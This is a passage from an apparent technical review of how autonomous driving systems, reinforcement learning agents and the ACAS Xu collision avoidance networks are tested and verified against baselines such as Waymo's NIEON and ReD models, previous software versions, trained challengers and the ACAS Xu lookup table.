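Waymo has published figures for a much smaller set. Scanlon and colleagues took fatal crashes from ten years in Chandler and put the Waymo Driver in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. They left out crashes in which that driver was struck from behind. Waymo reports that its system prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable crashes without an urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early to let another car turn. These cases never became conflicts, so they could not be used for a comparison with NIEON, which left 16 crashes that could.

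The Waymo Driver avoided 12 of the 16 collisions (75%) and NIEON avoided 10 (62.5%). NIEON made five of its remaining six collisions less severe. Overall, the Waymo Driver removed 93% of the serious injury risk and NIEON removed 84%. Scanlon and colleagues add that the Waymo Driver had the lower injury risk in every event. This can only mean that its risk was never higher than NIEON's, because the risk was zero for both when both avoided the collision.

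The Waymo Driver therefore avoided all ten collisions that NIEON avoided, plus two more. Only those two cases, where the outcomes differed, count in the McNemar test that EUROCONTROL used for ACAS Xa. If the two drivers were equally good, both cases would favour the Waymo Driver a quarter of the time, so the difference in collisions is weak evidence that the Waymo Driver is better. The injury results add some support because they also use the cases in which both drivers crashed. The paper appeared in April 2026, but Waymo had announced the same figures in 2022, and they describe the software of that time.

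NIEON, a model of an attentive driver with good reactions, would have avoided most of these fatal crashes. Kusano and colleagues cite this as evidence that NIEON is a demanding standard.

### The Reference Driver model

In June 2026 Waymo announced a successor called ReD, for Reference Driver. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it, which Waymo and Delft University of Technology carried out together. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that living things act to keep their observations close to what they expect and prefer. A driver prefers to keep up speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, keep a safety margin and, above all, not crash.

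The simulated driver receives the other car's apparent size and how fast that size is growing, rather than its exact position and speed, and cannot detect growth below a certain rate. From this the model forms many guesses about the other car's position and motion, and projects each one forward. The projections favour futures in which the other driver obeys the rules, until that driver visibly breaks them. The model updates its beliefs by revising the set of guesses with each new observation, which also changes the range of futures.

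The model then scores the driver's current plan against those futures. A poor score counts as surprise, and surprise accumulates from one time step to the next. When the total reaches a threshold, the model generates a limited number of new plans and adopts the one with the best score. Below the threshold, the driver keeps following the current plan.

In one simulation, two cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 1.5 seconds apart, and the one in front brakes hard.

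| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.8 s | The car in front starts to brake |
| 1.4 s | The simulated driver registers the braking |
| 2.0 s | Surprise reaches the threshold, and the new plan is to brake hard |
| 2.2 s | The driver's foot has moved to the brake pedal, and the car starts to slow |

The response time of 1.4 seconds comes out of the simulation. NIEON would get it from a fitted line.

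The model uses the same scoring to choose between braking and swerving. At low speed, braking loses little speed, so the model usually brakes and stays in lane. At high speed, braking loses more speed and may not stop the car in time, so the model usually swerves, often while braking. At 15 m/s, the choice depends on the gap, and a longer gap makes braking alone more likely. Schumann and colleagues found few studies of human drivers with enough detail to check this pattern.

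They had better data for two other situations. In a British driving simulator study, an oncoming car crossed into the participant's lane at one of three angles. Most participants escaped when the angle was steep or shallow. At the middle angle, the car came straight at them, it was unclear which way to swerve, and most crashed. The model reproduced this pattern and crashed in 82% of its runs at the middle angle. In a Canadian study, a car turned right at a red light into the participant's path. They had not adjusted the model to fit this study, but its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones.

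ReD improves on NIEON in several ways. It chooses a manoeuvre without knowing how the alternatives would turn out, and it can change its plan as the situation develops. Parts of NIEON need expert judgement, but ReD runs without human help, so Waymo can apply it to thousands of scenarios. Waymo says that ReD can also show how a competent driver stays out of a conflict. NIEON cannot do this because it takes over only once the conflict has begun.

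There is less evidence for that last ability. The model includes a preference for safety margins, and an earlier version dealt with driving past objects that block the view. But Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data in three situations, all of which involve another vehicle's sudden dangerous move. They also set the model's parameters by hand and tested it with only one other vehicle, which did not react to the driver. The model's account of vision covers objects straight ahead, and they note that it would need to be extended to handle a pedestrian who steps in from the side. Almost half of Waymo's scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix involve a pedestrian or cyclist.

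A realistic model of a human driver can also set too low a standard for safety. With the published settings, Schumann and colleagues' model crashed 82% of the time at the middle angle, so an automated car that crashed as often would match the baseline. When they let the model consider ten times as many plans, that rate fell to 52%. When they removed its uncertainty about the other car's movements, it avoided every collision in both simulator studies. These versions were worse models of people but safer drivers, at least in these scenarios. If the oncoming car had turned back into its own lane, an early swerve could have caused a crash.

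If NIEON avoids a crash that the automated car does not, the crash was avoidable, even if few people would have found the right manoeuvre. ReD is better for estimating what could reasonably be expected of a person. Waymo already uses ReD to assess its system, but its announcement gives no results.

A neural network trained on recordings of human driving may be a poor baseline. Schumann and colleagues tried one such network on the oncoming-car scenario, and it reproduced human behaviour poorly. They suspect that its training data contained too few emergencies.

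### Objections and replies

Waymo builds the baseline, chooses the scenarios, runs the simulator and decides how fast the simulated human reacts, so it could make its own system look better by simulating a slightly slower human. Waymo replies in part that it has published its methods and that NIEON's reactions come from data on real drivers. The check on whether a group of scenarios is hard enough also uses only NIEON's results, so Waymo cannot use it to pick scenarios that its own system passes. For ReD, the company has released research code under a non-commercial licence and is working with regulators and the standards body SAE. Outsiders can therefore examine the human model, but they cannot repeat the comparison without the scenarios and the Waymo Driver.

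The test also covers only conflicts that somebody else starts, so it would miss a system that causes conflicts by pulling out in front of people. It would also miss a system that drives too fast past parked cars, because NIEON enters the conflict at the system's speed. If a child runs out, both drivers may be going too fast to stop, and the comparison would show no difference. The test doesn't count what happens afterwards either, such as a third car hitting the one that swerved. Kusano and colleagues answer that Waymo covers other dangers with other methods, including hazard analysis and large simulations of ordinary driving.

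That answer is reasonable, but one of their arguments for the choice of scenarios is not, because it assumes that the automated system would pass scenarios it hasn't been tested on. They say that adding scenarios that NIEON passes easily would not affect the result, since both drivers would pass. In the same passage they accept that the system might fail in new ways where a human would cope easily, and they leave such failures to the other methods. An adaptive search like the one for ACAS X could look for these failures directly. Waymo prefers a fixed set of scenarios because it allows a fair comparison between software versions.

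Finally, a good total can hide individual losses. The 35 safety groups reduce this problem, since a system cannot make up for hitting pedestrians by being good at avoiding trucks. But losses and gains still cancel within a group, which contains about 370 scenarios on average. The Waymo Driver could crash in 20 scenarios that NIEON survives and offset those losses by surviving 20 others in which NIEON crashes. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to require a win in every scenario, because NIEON always gets the best of three manoeuvres. This is a fair reason not to fail a system over a single loss, but the losses are still worth examining, and a list of them would be more useful to an engineer than the total.

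The baseline can also shift when the software changes. One new release braked earlier and harder for pedestrians, whereas the previous one had passed close by them. This caused more simulated collisions and also changed when NIEON began its manoeuvre. Kusano and colleagues judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it because the release still met the criterion.

### What regulators required in 2026

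The UN's earlier regulation on automated lane keeping specified a simulated driver for manufacturers to use. Its new rules for automated driving in general, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, require a safety case instead of specifying a simulated driver or a single pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

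The competent and careful human driver is therefore a general standard, and manufacturers have to explain how they apply it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, draft UN guidance allows them to compare their system with a reference driver, show that it behaves like a good driver, or combine the two. The draft does not rank these approaches. So a manufacturer could submit results from a model like NIEON or ReD, and the approval authority would have to judge whether the simulated driver was good enough. The UN could adopt the guidance in March 2027.

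The rules are not yet fully in force. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved them in June 2026, but a United Nations (2026) notification of 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object. The global technical regulation takes effect only through national law, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country may adopt all or parts of it, or none if it gives reasons.

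Britain is writing its own description of a careful driver. The legal standard for human drivers there is already "careful and competent", as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends it to self-driving vehicles. The government's draft safety principles, published for consultation in June 2026, describe how such a driver behaves, for example in anticipating hazards and dealing with other road users. Parliament is due to consider the final version in 2027.

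According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a second aim of the Act is for self-driving vehicles to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. Waymo's collision avoidance testing could not show this by itself, because its scenarios are not weighted by how often each kind of conflict occurs.

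## What can be used when there is no trusted baseline?

ACAS X could be compared with TCAS, and Waymo built its own model of a careful driver. The developers of a new robot or a game-playing agent usually have neither kind of baseline. They can still compare the policy with its own previous version, a rival trained on the policy's test data, or a solution found by a search program. None of these has a track record like TCAS's, so when one differs from the policy under test, the tester needs some other reason to think it is right.

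### The previous version

Using the previous version as a baseline is difficult because updates are meant to change behaviour. If the new version of a driving system brakes later than the old one, the change may be an improvement the engineers wanted or a fault they introduced by accident.

To tell these apart, Yousefizadeh and colleagues added a second kind of comparison in CoCoMagic, a test generator they introduced in September 2025. This comparison uses metamorphic relations, which are rules about how a system's output should change when its input changes in a known way. The standard example is testing a program that computes sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that the program gives the same answer for 1.3 and 1.3 + 2π. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. Similarly, a tester may not know how fast a car should approach a junction, but can expect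 it to go more slowly if a pedestrian is on the crossing.

A metamorphic relation has two parts. The input relation describes how to turn a source scenario into a follow-up scenario, and the output relation describes what should then happen to the system's behaviour. Yousefizadeh and colleagues took 11 relations from earlier research. In five of them, the car should slow down, for example when night falls, rain starts or a pedestrian appears at the roadside. In the other six, the car is avoiding an obstacle, and its steering should stay the same when the tester changes a detail such as the car's speed or the size of the obstacle.

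Each test needs four runs, because both versions drive both the source scenario s and the follow-up scenario q(s), where q is the change. For each version, a number E measures how badly its two runs break the output relation. If E is zero or negative, the version has kept the relation. The search looks for the s and q that give the largest value of

Diff(s, q) = | max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0) |

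Some invented values show how this works.

| Old version | New version | Diff |
|---|---|---|
| keeps the relation (E = −0.5) | breaks it (E = 1.2) | 1.2 |
| breaks it (E = 1.2) | keeps it (E = −0.5) | 1.2 |
| breaks it (E = 2.0) | breaks it (E = 2.1) | 0.1 |
| keeps it (E = −0.5) | keeps it (E = −2.0) | 0 |

The first row shows the case that worries engineers most. The second is an improvement, but it scores just as high because the formula ignores the sign of the difference. The third is the worst behaviour in the table, but it scores very low in the search because the update did not cause it.

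CoCoMagic evolves the scenarios and the changes in two separate populations, a method known as cooperative co-evolution. It pairs each scenario with several changes and scores the scenario by the highest Diff among those pairs. It scores changes the same way. A promising scenario therefore survives even if most of the changes paired with it were unsuitable. Scenarios and changes with high scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation, which the algorithm produces by mixing the parents' features and altering some at random.

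A penalty keeps the search close to realistic traffic. Yousefizadeh and colleagues recorded about 800 scenes while the driving system drove around simulated towns. If neither scenario in a pair is similar enough to any recorded scene, the algorithm divides the score by e^(6.66x), where x is the distance beyond the limit. An x of 0.1 cuts the score almost in half.

CoCoMagic was tested in the CARLA simulator on InterFuser, a driving system that combines camera and laser data. The old version was the model its developers had released, and the new version was the same model after retraining on additional data. Each search was limited to 500 tests and took about seven and a half hours. For the relations about slowing down, the tests that CoCoMagic found had an average Diff of 1.55, which was 53% higher than an ordinary genetic algorithm with a single population (1.01) and 40% higher than random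 sampling (1.11). CoCoMagic also found distinct tests sooner. On a measure that counts how many each method had found throughout the search, it scored 126% higher than the genetic algorithm and 169% higher than random sampling. The genetic algorithm did better only when the tests had to be very different from one another and mild differences counted.

In one test, the car crosses a junction in clear weather. The modified test adds rain and a pedestrian on the crossing. The old version stops at a safe distance, while the new version keeps its speed and passes close to the pedestrian.

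CoCoMagic also summarises its findings as simple rules. In one set, the retrained system did worse when it was moving slowly with a pedestrian very close on its left, and better when it was moving slowly in the dark. Four industry experts rated ten such rules at 4.0 out of 5 for clarity and 3.8 for usefulness in deciding what to test next. The sample is small, but a rule like this is more useful to an engineer than hundreds of separate scenarios.

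The penalty for unrealistic scenarios had little effect by itself. When Yousefizadeh and colleagues combined it with starting the search from recorded scenes, the tests were 47% closer to recorded traffic than with neither measure, but the average Diff fell by 35%. The largest differences between the versions were therefore in unusual situations.

The reliability of these results depends mainly on the relations. Suppose the old version drives at 50 km/h in sunshine and 40 km/h in rain, and the new one drives at 40 km/h in both. The new version is never faster than the old one, but the search reports it as worse because it breaks the relation that requires slowing down in rain. The steering relations are even more doubtful, since a driver who passes an obstacle at higher speed has good reason to steer differently. Yousefizadeh and colleagues accept that a relation can be too strict, and adjusted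 theirs after a pilot experiment. They also measured false alarms, but only those caused by random variation in the simulator. Of 412 differences that first looked large enough to matter, 53 (13%) disappeared when they repeated the runs.

They describe a broken relation as evidence about one safety property and leave people to decide whether to release the update. This limit is sensible because the old version may have kept the relation and still driven badly.

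For *From Research to Practice*, a review of research on testing automated driving, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at one carmaker. The practitioners initially thought CoCoMagic could support regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work, but they had only heard a presentation and had not tried the tool. They had a related problem, how to reuse safety evidence when the software changes rapidly, and five of them rated its importance at 3.8 out of 5 on average. The two top-rated questions, at 4.4, were how to test systems that use one network from sensors to steering, and how to argue that such testing is complete. Song and colleagues found 16 studies on the first question and only one on the second.

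### A challenger trained on the policy's own test data

The first release of a system has no previous version to use as a baseline. For this case, He and colleagues developed Delta, which trains a rival, called the challenger, on data that safety testing produces anyway.

Delta starts with two hours of safety fuzzing. Fuzzing runs a program on many slightly altered inputs, in this case starting states, to see if any of them break it. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, a starting state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The fuzzer adds a small random amount to each of these four numbers, runs the agent from the new state and records any failure. Delta also saves every state, action and reward from these runs.

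It then trains the challenger by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data without acting in the environment. He and colleagues tried three algorithms. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions. BCQ searches for better actions, but only among those similar to the recorded ones. CQL gives low value estimates to actions that are rare in the data. BCQ and CQL are conservative because an untried action can look excellent when no recorded run shows how it ends.

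The challenger can beat the agent that supplied all its training data by combining parts of different runs. Suppose two recorded runs pass through the same state. One reached it quickly and then wasted time, and the other reached it slowly and then finished quickly. Offline reinforcement learning can join the first run's beginning to the second run's ending, a combination that the agent never produced. The challenger doesn't have to be better everywhere. If it earns more reward than the agent from one particular start, then the agent could have done better from that start.

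A second round of fuzzing, also two hours long, looks for such starts. Delta keeps a pool of starting states and gives each one a score, called its energy:

E = αD + βA + λ(1 − I)

The weights α, β and λ set the importance of three measurements:

- D is the novelty of the states in the agent's run. A neural network with fixed random weights converts each state into numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. Its predictions are accurate for states like those it has already seen and poor for unfamiliar ones, so the size of the error indicates novelty.
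- A = exp(R_c − R_a), where R_c and R_a are the total rewards of the challenger and the agent. It equals 1 when they earn the same.
- I is the overlap between the two runs, measured as the share of the regions visited by the agent that the challenger also visited.

Delta picks a starting state with a probability proportional to its energy, alters it slightly and runs both policies from the result. The altered state joins the pool if its novelty is above the pool's average, if its overlap is below average, or if the challenger earned more reward. Delta returns more often to states with a larger gap in the challenger's favour. This effect is very strong because A grows exponentially with the gap. A gap of 1 gives an A of 2.7, and a gap of 10 gives about 22,000. A run earns more than 3,000 in some of the environments, so unless the software rescales the rewards, Delta would nearly always pick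 from a few states with large gaps.

He et al. tested Delta on five standard environments. The table gives the results for challengers trained with BCQ, which found the most issues. An issue is a starting state from which the challenger earned more reward than the agent. The last column gives the number of groups of similar runs by the agent from those states. This number depends on how similar two runs must be to count as one pattern, and the table uses the middle of three settings.

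| Environment | Task | Agent's average reward | Challenger's average reward | Issues | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | keep a pole upright | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 25 |
| MountainCar | get a weak car up a hill | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 3 |
| Acrobot | swing a two-part pendulum up to a target height | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 131 |
| Hopper | hop forward on one leg | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 | 94 |
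| Walker2D | walk on two legs | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 | 1,111 |

Delta found an average of 2,518 issues per environment. It found 50.2% more than the best of three other fuzzing methods, averaged over the five environments. All the methods used the same challenger and ran for two hours, so the gain comes from how Delta chooses starting states. However, the other methods were built to find crashes. No existing tool was designed for the same job as Delta, as far as He and colleagues knew.

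The number of issues is a poor measure of how good the agent is. Delta has a setting for the smallest gap that counts as an issue, but He and colleagues left it at zero in all their experiments. In MountainCar, where the policy loses one point per step, an issue is counted even if the challenger reaches the top only one step sooner. Two equally good policies could produce thousands of issues under this rule, because each would do slightly better from some starts. The Acrobot challenger was, if anything, slightly worse than the agent on average, yet Delta found more issues there than anywhere else. In MountainCar, the challenger trained with CQL had a higher average reward than the one trained with BCQ, but Delta found only 2,144 issues with it, compared with 3,752 with the BCQ challenger. It would be useful to also count the starts from which the agent beats the challenger, much as the ACAS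 X researchers ran their search in reverse.

Many issues are also near-duplicates. The 3,752 issues in MountainCar fall into three patterns of behaviour. He and colleagues reasonably count starting states because a developer can rerun them, but the number of patterns better indicates how much there is to fix.

A policy can also earn more reward while being less safe. A walking robot, for example, might earn more by moving faster while coming closer to a fall. He et al. have some evidence that reward and safety improve together in their environments. They trained each agent further on the runs in which the challenger had beaten it, then repeated the safety fuzzing. Failures fell from 77 to none in CartPole, from 1,184 to 265 in Acrobot and from 154 to 106 in Hopper.

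These results are weaker support than they seem, because in three of the environments a safety failure is little more than a low reward. In Acrobot, a run fails if its reward is below −100. In MountainCar, a run fails if the car takes too long, and each step lowers the reward by one point. In CartPole, the agent earns reward by keeping the pole up and fails if the pole tips too far. Hopper and Walker2D are better tests because the robot also earns reward for speed, and failures still dropped by about 31% in Hopper and 58% in Walker2D. But a fall ends the run, so the robot stops earning reward, which means safety and reward are closely linked there too. In a task where a dangerous shortcut earns a high reward, Delta could report the safer policy as the faulty one.

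The challenger may also repeat the agent's mistakes, because it learns only from states that the safety fuzzing reached, and the data from those states contains mostly the agent's own choices. If the agent always handles a situation badly, the data may not contain a better way to handle it. He et al. accept that Delta can miss issues for this reason, and they recommend using it only after thorough safety testing. A poorly trained challenger would also fail to win, so a challenger's failure doesn't confirm that the agent is close to optimal, although they argue that it does.

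In these five environments, the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result. For environments with random events, He and colleagues run each policy five times from every start and use a statistical test to decide whether the challenger is better. In a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, Delta found 88 issues this way, compared with 1,739 in ordinary Hopper. Part of the drop comes from the repeated runs, which leave time for only about a fifth as many starts. The rest probably reflects small gaps that are not statistically significant, although the agent was also different. The test can still wrongly flag up to one in twenty starts where neither policy is better.

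### A solution found by search

A tester can also search for a solution directly, without a second policy. Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) did this in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* for agents that had learned to play the video game Super Mario Bros. Mario has to reach the end of a level without falling into a gap or touching an enemy.

The program uses depth-first search. It tries one action after another until Mario dies, then goes back to the last point where an untried action remains and continues from there. When Mario reaches the end of the level, the program removes the dead ends. The remaining sequence of states and actions is the reference trace. It completes the level, though not necessarily in the fastest way.

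The dead ends also show where the level is dangerous. Tappler and colleagues call a state bad if every policy would eventually die from it. A boundary state isn't bad itself, but a wrong action in it can lead to a bad state. For example, Mario running towards a gap is in a boundary state at the last moment he can still jump. In practice, the program treats a state on the reference trace as a boundary state if the search had to turn back from the next state it tried.

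If the game has random elements, trying an action once is not enough to see all its possible outcomes. Let p be the probability of the least likely outcome and c the desired chance of seeing it at least once. The program must try the action log(1 − c) / log(1 − p) times. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, that is 22 attempts at every action in every state, so the search takes a lot of computation when rare events matter.

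A safety test replays the reference trace up to a boundary state and then hands control to the agent for 40 steps. The agent fails if Mario dies. Other tests hand over control a few steps earlier or later. All of these tests start the agent on the reference trace, so each has a known way to survive. Another set tries every combination of actions just before the boundary. These tests can leave the trace, and some may put Mario in a position he cannot survive.

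Tappler and colleagues tested three agents that differed in the actions available to them. All had trained for 80,000 episodes, twice as many as the developers of the training method suggest. The agent that could only run fast and jump to the right failed 10% of the tests that started exactly at a boundary state. The agent with the largest set of actions failed about 38%. Failures were least common at the boundary states early in the level, which the agents had visited most often in training. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training the agents had taken several days on a computer cluster.

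Tappler and colleagues also used the reference trace to set a standard for performance. A genetic algorithm altered the trace's actions over 50 generations, favouring sequences that earned high rewards or reached new parts of the level. They call the results fuzz traces. They replayed the first part of a fuzz trace, let the agent finish the level from there, and compared its reward with the fuzz trace's. None of the agents came close to the fuzz traces after 20,000 episodes of training. After 80,000, only the agent with the fewest actions beat them, and only when it took over early in the level.

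These experiments also provide evidence on Delta's assumption that a policy with more reward is better. Agents with more reward tended to fail less, with a correlation of −0.7 between reward and the frequency of failure across all the agents, stages of training and types of test. But among the agents trained for 20,000 episodes, the safest one earned the least reward. Tappler and colleagues suggest that the penalty for losing a life may have been too small to make the agent with the most actions play safely.

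A reference trace is strong evidence for a single situation. If the agent dies at a point the trace gets past, someone can watch the replay to see what the agent should have done. The trace is much less useful elsewhere, because it is a fixed list of actions and not a policy. If Mario is slightly to one side of the recorded path, the next action on the list may be the wrong one. The method also needs a simulator that can return to earlier states or replay them, and few enough actions for the search to work through. The search in Super Mario Bros. used only two, running and jumping to the right. Tappler and colleagues point out that recordings of human players could replace the search where it would be too slow. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, a later paper by Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, used data of this kind to train and repair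 policies.

### A learned model of the environment

To get recommended actions for more than a single path, a tester needs a model of how the environment responds to actions. If no such model exists, the tester can estimate one from recorded runs using automata learning, which *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) describes as a way to build formal models of systems from interaction or data. The result is usually a finite automaton, a diagram of states with arrows that show which action leads from one state to another.

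The difficulty is that positions and speeds vary continuously, so a recorded run almost never visits exactly the same state twice. Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, deal with this as follows:

1. They collect 2,500 runs from a trained agent.
2. If a state consists of many numbers, they reduce it to the few that best predict the agent's actions.
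3. They sort the states into between 128 and 512 groups of similar ones.
4. An algorithm builds an automaton from the sequences of groups and actions. It merges two points in the data if what happens after them is statistically similar, and it estimates a probability for each arrow.
5. A program called a model checker calculates which action in each state gives the best chance of reaching the goal.
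6. They try out the resulting policy in the real environment, add the new runs to the data and build a better automaton. They repeat this 15 to 25 times.

The finished models had between 213 and 1,122 states, although the recorded runs contained between 210,000 and 560,000 time steps. A model gives the chance of success for every action in every state, so a tester can compare the agent's choice with the best available action, even in states that the agent or the best policy would never reach.

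The reliability of that "best" action depends on the model. The policy calculated for CartPole succeeded in 88% of runs. In Lunar Lander, where the task is to land a spacecraft on a pad, the policy succeeded in 81% of runs when a person chose how to simplify the states, but in only 35% when the computer did so automatically. In Acrobot, the figures were 42% and 4%. An agent that disagrees with a policy that often fails may well be right. When the Lunar Lander policy did not land, it usually hovered near the pad, which a comparison that counts only successful landings would treat the same as a crash.

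The conference version, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), uses the model only to spread tests over many different situations, then runs pairs of trained agents through them. In some pairs, the agents' failure rates differed significantly. An inaccurate model does less harm here because it affects which situations are tested but not whether an agent is judged to have failed. The comparison only ranks the agents, though. If one fails in 20% of the tests and the other in 30%, the first is the better choice, but it may still be too dangerous to use.

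## Can two policies be proved to choose the same action everywhere?

All the comparisons so far run two policies on particular scenarios, so they can miss differences that don't appear in those scenarios. A mathematical proof can cover a whole range of situations at once, but it needs a precisely described baseline and a learned policy small enough to analyse. ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for drones, has both.

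### Replacing a table with a network

The ACAS Xu table for horizontal manoeuvres gives a cost for each of five advisories in each of 120 million states. A state consists of the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system picks the advisory with the lowest cost. If the actual state falls between table entries, the system can use the nearest entry.

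Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to reproduce these costs, which cut the memory needed from over 2 GB to a few megabytes. But the best two advisories often have nearly equal costs, so a tiny error can reverse their order. When trained to minimise the average squared error, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74% of the time. Increasing the penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or another one look better raised agreement to between 90 and 94%.

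In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network did slightly better than the table on measures of safety and unnecessary alerts. But a good average doesn't rule out a rare, dangerous error, and aviation authorities have accepted the table but not the network.

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, therefore treated the table as the specification. They compared an existing design of 45 small networks with two larger ones. They trained and tested on the whole table, which is normally bad practice because a network can memorise its training data, but in this case they wanted the networks to memorise the table.

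The best of the three designs agreed with the table in 95.8% of all states, but in only 89% of states where the aircraft were within 20,000 feet of each other and 76% of states at the shortest ranges. The overall figure is higher because the table nearly always gives "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are far apart, which is easy to copy. At very short range, the advisories' scores are close together, and the network often gets their order wrong.

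### Checking one box at a time

To find every place where a network might depart from the table, Damour and colleagues cut the space of inputs into boxes along the table's grid. With three inputs, each box has eight corners, and each corner is a table entry. Let T(b) be the set of advisories that the table can give in box b, and N(b) the set that the network can choose at any point in the box. The network passes if

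N(b) ⊆ T(b)

Every advisory that the network can choose in the box must be one that the table can choose there. If the table gives "strong left" at all eight corners, the network must choose "strong left" at every point inside. If the table gives "weak left" at three corners and "strong left" at five, the network may choose either one anywhere in the box, but not "clear of conflict".

To prove that two policies choose the same action everywhere in a box, a verifier has to use the structure of the network, because the box contains infinitely many points and they can't all be tested. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x), so it is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs the sum unchanged. For any fixed combination of on and off neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations,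 and an exact solver may have to work through a great many of them.

An approximate verifier avoids this by calculating, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain every value each neuron can take in the box. The range may be wider than necessary. If it still excludes every forbidden advisory, the box passes. If not, the box is undecided, because the network may break the rule or the range may just be too wide. Damour and colleagues ran an approximate verifier called DeepPoly on every box, then gave the undecided boxes to two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet.

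They fixed the speeds of both aircraft and assumed no vertical separation, which left three inputs and 304,000 boxes.

| Network design | DeepPoly's time | Boxes DeepPoly proved | Exact solvers' time | Boxes that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing (13,305 parameters per network) | 14 min | 77.2% | 63 h | 24,057 (7.9%) |
| Larger (15,855) | 15 min | 78.7% | 48 h | 6,912 (2.3%) |
| Largest (28,229) | 16 min | 78.2% | 56 h | 1,664 (0.5%) |

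DeepPoly took about 3 milliseconds per box, while the exact solvers took about 3 seconds for each box that DeepPoly left undecided. At that rate, the exact solvers would have needed nine to twelve days for all 304,000 boxes, although they would probably have been faster on the easy ones.

An undecided result is weak evidence of a real disagreement. For the largest design, DeepPoly left about 66,000 boxes undecided, and the exact solvers proved all but 1,664 of them. DeepPoly did best where the costs of the advisories were far apart. Most of the difficult boxes were in areas where the system issues turn advisories.

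### Reverting to the table

The boxes that fail go on a list. The aircraft carries this list along with the matching part of the table, which Damour and colleagues call the safety net. Before each decision, once a second, a small program works out which box the aircraft is in. If the box is on the list, the system uses the table. Otherwise it uses the network.

The lists of boxes are tiny because each box takes up 24 bytes, which hold a lower and an upper limit on each of its three inputs.

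| Network design | Networks | List of failed boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 102.6 MB | 564 kB | 103.2 MB |
| Larger | 122.4 MB | 162 kB | 122.7 MB |
| Largest | 217.8 MB | 39 kB | 217.8 MB |

The full table takes about 4 GB, so even the largest design saves about 95% of the memory. Replacing the existing design with the largest one shortens the list by about half a megabyte but makes the network 115 MB larger. If memory were all that mattered, the least accurate network would be best, because the list needed to fall back on the table takes up so little space.

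The sizes given for the networks are surprisingly large, since at four bytes per parameter all 45 networks would need only 2.4 MB in the existing design and 5.1 MB in the largest. Slides by Pagetti (2023), a co-author of the paper, give a reduction from 4 GB to 3 MB, which fits this estimate much better. If the slides are right, the list makes up a bigger share of the total, but the saving is also far greater.

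### What the proof does not cover

The proof holds only for one pair of speeds, 438 feet per second for the drone and 414 for the other aircraft. Damour and colleagues argue that this is usually the worst case and that the decisions are similar at lower speeds. That is a reasonable basis for a demonstration, but it doesn't prove anything about other speeds. Covering them all would take about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same pace, the exact solvers would need eight to ten months, unless the work were shared among many computers. If the same share of boxes failed, the list for the existing design would grow to about 116 MB, larger than the networks themselves.

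Damour and colleagues say they guarantee that the system's outputs will exactly match the table's, but this holds only in boxes where the table has a single answer, which make up 87% of the total. In the other 13%, the network may choose an advisory that the table gives at the opposite corner of the box. This is often harmless, because the costs of two advisories tend to be close where the table switches between them. But at short range the cost of "clear of conflict" jumps sharply from one entry to the next, so a small shift in the boundary could matter more there.

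Two policies that choose the same action in every individual state can still choose differently when sensor errors make the state uncertain. Julian and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu considers several possible states, averages each advisory's costs over them, weighted by likelihood, and picks the advisory with the lowest average. The invented costs below show how this can lead to different choices when two states are equally likely.

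| | State A | State B | Average | Choice after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | left 1, right 2 | left 10, right 3 | left 5.5, right 2.5 | right |
| Network | left 1, right 9 | left 4, right 3 | left 2.5, right 6 | left |

Both policies choose left in state A and right in state B, so the network would pass the box check in both states. The averages differ because the network ranks the actions correctly but gets their costs wrong. To rule out such a difference, a proof would have to bound the error in the costs.

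Finally, the property concerns single decisions, so it is an open-loop result. If the system always made the same choice as the table, it would fly the same path and be just as safe. But wherever it may choose differently, it can reach states that the table would have avoided. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed a network version of ACAS Xu in closed loop and found it unsafe. They note that most earlier work on these networks had looked only at open-loop properties. Their networks cannot revert to the table, so their result does not show that the combined system is unsafe. Damour and colleagues planned to add simulations and an analysis of the states that their system can reach.

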